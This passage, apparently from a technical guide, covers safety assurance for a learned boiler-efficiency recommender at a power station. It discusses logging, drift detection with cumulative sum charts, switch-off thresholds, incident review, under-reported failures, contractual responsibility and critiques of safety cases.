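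Small random variations in the advice would be even more informative. If the software sometimes moves a recommended setting by one point and records the probability of doing so, engineers know exactly how likely each recommendation was. That removes one difficulty of off-policy evaluation, at least when operators carry out the advice. But deliberate variation is a form of exploration, so it needs its own safety case, even within a range that operators already use.

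### Monitoring the recommender in use

CISA warns that changes to production processes can make a model less accurate. It also warns that a reliable audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulations require one, so the owner should decide what to record before the system makes its first recommendation.

| What to log | Details |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Every value the policy received, its age, and who entered any value by hand |
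| Outputs | Each recommendation, any change made by the filter, and the software version |
| Operator's response | What the operator changed, when, and the reason for any override |
| Outcomes | Coal used per unit of electricity, emissions, alarms, trips and valve movements |

Staff should be able to add to the logs but not alter them. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tamper-evident logs and versioned policies. It is mainly about AI agents built on language models, but both measures are just as useful for a boiler policy, because investigators need to know which version produced the advice.

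#### Detecting drift

Eide and Holt define drift as the distance between a system's present state S(t) and the approved region B:

Δ(t) = inf over b in B of ‖S(t) − b‖.

The distance is zero inside the region and positive outside it. In practice, nobody can measure it as a single number, so an owner has to monitor several substitute measures.

One substitute is the range of each input, such as coal moisture or air temperature. Input ranges can reveal unfamiliar coal but may miss a worn valve, because every reading can look normal even when the valve has less effect than before. Prediction error is a better test for wear, and engineers can check it each day by comparing the efficiency the simulator predicted for the chosen settings with the measured efficiency.

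A cumulative sum chart detects a small, lasting change in that error. Let z_t be the day's error, in standard deviations above its usual average. The chart starts at zero and adds each day's excess:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5).

The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds 5. If the average error rises by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about ten days. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years, assuming the daily errors are independent and normally distributed. An owner who runs 30 such charts should expect a false alarm about once a month, and more often if errors on neighbouring days are similar.

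#### Deciding when to switch off

Frequent false alarms need a cheap response. Eide and Holt make this point for robots, and reserve an immediate stop for signals such as a collision or a broken force limit. A boiler owner could use three levels of response, with these illustrative thresholds:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Following the advice breaks a hard limit, a recommendation gets past the filter that should have blocked it, or a trip has no known cause | Switch the recommender off and begin an incident review |
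| The coal is not on the approved list, a required sensor fails, or a mill is out of service | Hide the advice until the condition ends |
| A drift chart raises an alarm, or the override rate doubles within a week | Investigate within three days, and switch off if the cause is still unknown after seven |

The owner should investigate if the override rate doubles, because operators often notice a problem before it shows up in the charts, though the increase doesn't prove that the policy is wrong. The owner should also investigate if overrides almost stop, because crews may no longer be checking the recommendations.

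The owner also needs people who can act on the alarms. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a US grid operator's experience. During the pandemic, weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, so assumptions based on earlier demand may no longer have held. They find it hard to know when a gradual decline in a model's performance calls for a backup system or retraining. PJM dropped a promising forecasting model because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. In another project, software found unusual market bids, but nobody had decided what to do about them.

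#### Reviewing an incident

The review should begin by saving the logs and the exact policy version, so that engineers can give the policy the same inputs again. If it repeats the bad advice, they correct any faulty readings and run it once more. If the advice becomes sensible, the sensors are the likely cause. If it doesn't, the fault may be in the policy, its reward or its training records. They should also examine the hours before the incident, because a series of acceptable actions can leave a boiler in a dangerous state. Imrie and colleagues likewise recommend that a policy's error log cover sequences of states.

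Eide and Holt would quarantine a single bad result until a second observation or a check of its origin confirms it, because otherwise one faulty sensor could permanently restrict a good system. That is sensible for a performance score, but after a near miss in a boiler, the recommender should stay off until the engineers have finished checking.

Before switching the system back on after an incident, the owner should identify which claim in the safety case was wrong and revise it. Every later version must then be tested against the incident, as Eide and Holt also propose. If other plants use the same software, the vendor should tell their operators about the incident immediately.

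### What an empty incident record can show

Public accident databases rely largely on news coverage and voluntary reports, so they can miss most failures in a power station. If an owner searches them and finds few accidents caused by learned recommenders, that is weak evidence that such systems are safe.

Suppose 50 plants use recommenders and each has a harmful failure every five years, which makes ten failures a year. Staff notice half of the failures, trace one in five of the noticed failures to the recommender, and make one in twenty of the traced failures public. A public database would receive one report every 20 years. A search covering five years would find nothing 78% of the time, although 50 harmful failures had occurred.

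Advisory mode makes the record even less complete. If an operator follows bad advice and the boiler trips, the plant may record an operator error. Wasted coal and faster corrosion may never count as incidents.

A lack of reported failures is better evidence against failures that everyone would notice, such as an explosion or a large blackout, than against failures that could go unnoticed, but only if many recommenders have been running for long enough. Public databases rarely give the number of systems in use or their operating hours, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from the number of reports. A single detailed report can still help other owners by showing how a failure happened and giving them something to test.

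The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which should eventually improve the record of failures in Europe. The duty won't cover every efficiency recommender or most near misses. An owner can learn more by asking the vendor for a list of failures, near misses and withdrawn versions at every site.

### Dividing responsibility

The vendor should be responsible for describing the policy's limits accurately, because it knows the training data, the reward and the failed experiments. The owner knows the boiler and decides how people use the advice, so neither can write the whole safety case alone. AMLAS assumes that someone else has already defined the system's safety requirements correctly, so a vendor could complete all six AMLAS stages for a policy that meets the wrong requirements. The owner therefore has to supply the requirements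 and defend them.

The contract should give the owner access to the logs, advance notice of every update and the right to refuse one. The vendor should not be able to change the policy remotely without the owner's approval. The contract should let any operator switch the recommender off, but only a named engineer switch it back on after an incident. It should also state whether the vendor still accepts responsibility for the policy if the owner retrains it in-house. Under the AI Act, an owner who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

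Regulators are better placed to set acceptable levels of risk, inspect records and order a system to stop than to approve every set of network weights. They can require evidence that a vendor would prefer to keep private and warn other plants about a shared fault. However, an inspector who finds the paperwork complete learns little about whether the learned policy works well when the coal is wet.

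An independent assessor can examine the technical evidence in more detail. The assessor should have no financial interest in the approval, and should be able to run new tests and see the results of failed ones. Someone from another department may be independent enough to assess a system that gives low-risk advice on saving coal. For closed-loop control of burner air, the owner should use an outside organisation, because colleagues may find it hard to stop a project the company has invested heavily in.

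### Discipline or confirmation

Supporters of safety cases argue that preparing one makes people write down the conditions, link each claim to evidence and admit what they are assuming. Without this, a DeepThermal owner might never ask whether the acceptance checks covered low load or a failed mill. The next engineer can also use the written case to see which tests to repeat when the coal changes.

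Critics reply that the safety-case format encourages people to confirm a decision they have already made, because the writer starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. Even the definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt requires a "compelling" case, and a compelling case can be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard it was supposed to find. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, after some 30 years of flying.

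Imrie and colleagues mention a 2024 safety case for a small self-driving car in which researchers applied three AMLAS stages to a policy that already existed. The same could easily happen with a recommender that has run for a year without an accident. Preparing a safety case this late can still reveal faults, but the developers have already chosen the reward and the training data, and changing them is expensive.

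An owner should write down the claims, pass marks and reasons for refusal before signing the purchase contract, while it can still reject the system at little cost. A second team should then have the time and budget to argue that the system is unsafe, and should send its report directly to the person who signs the approval, not through the project manager.
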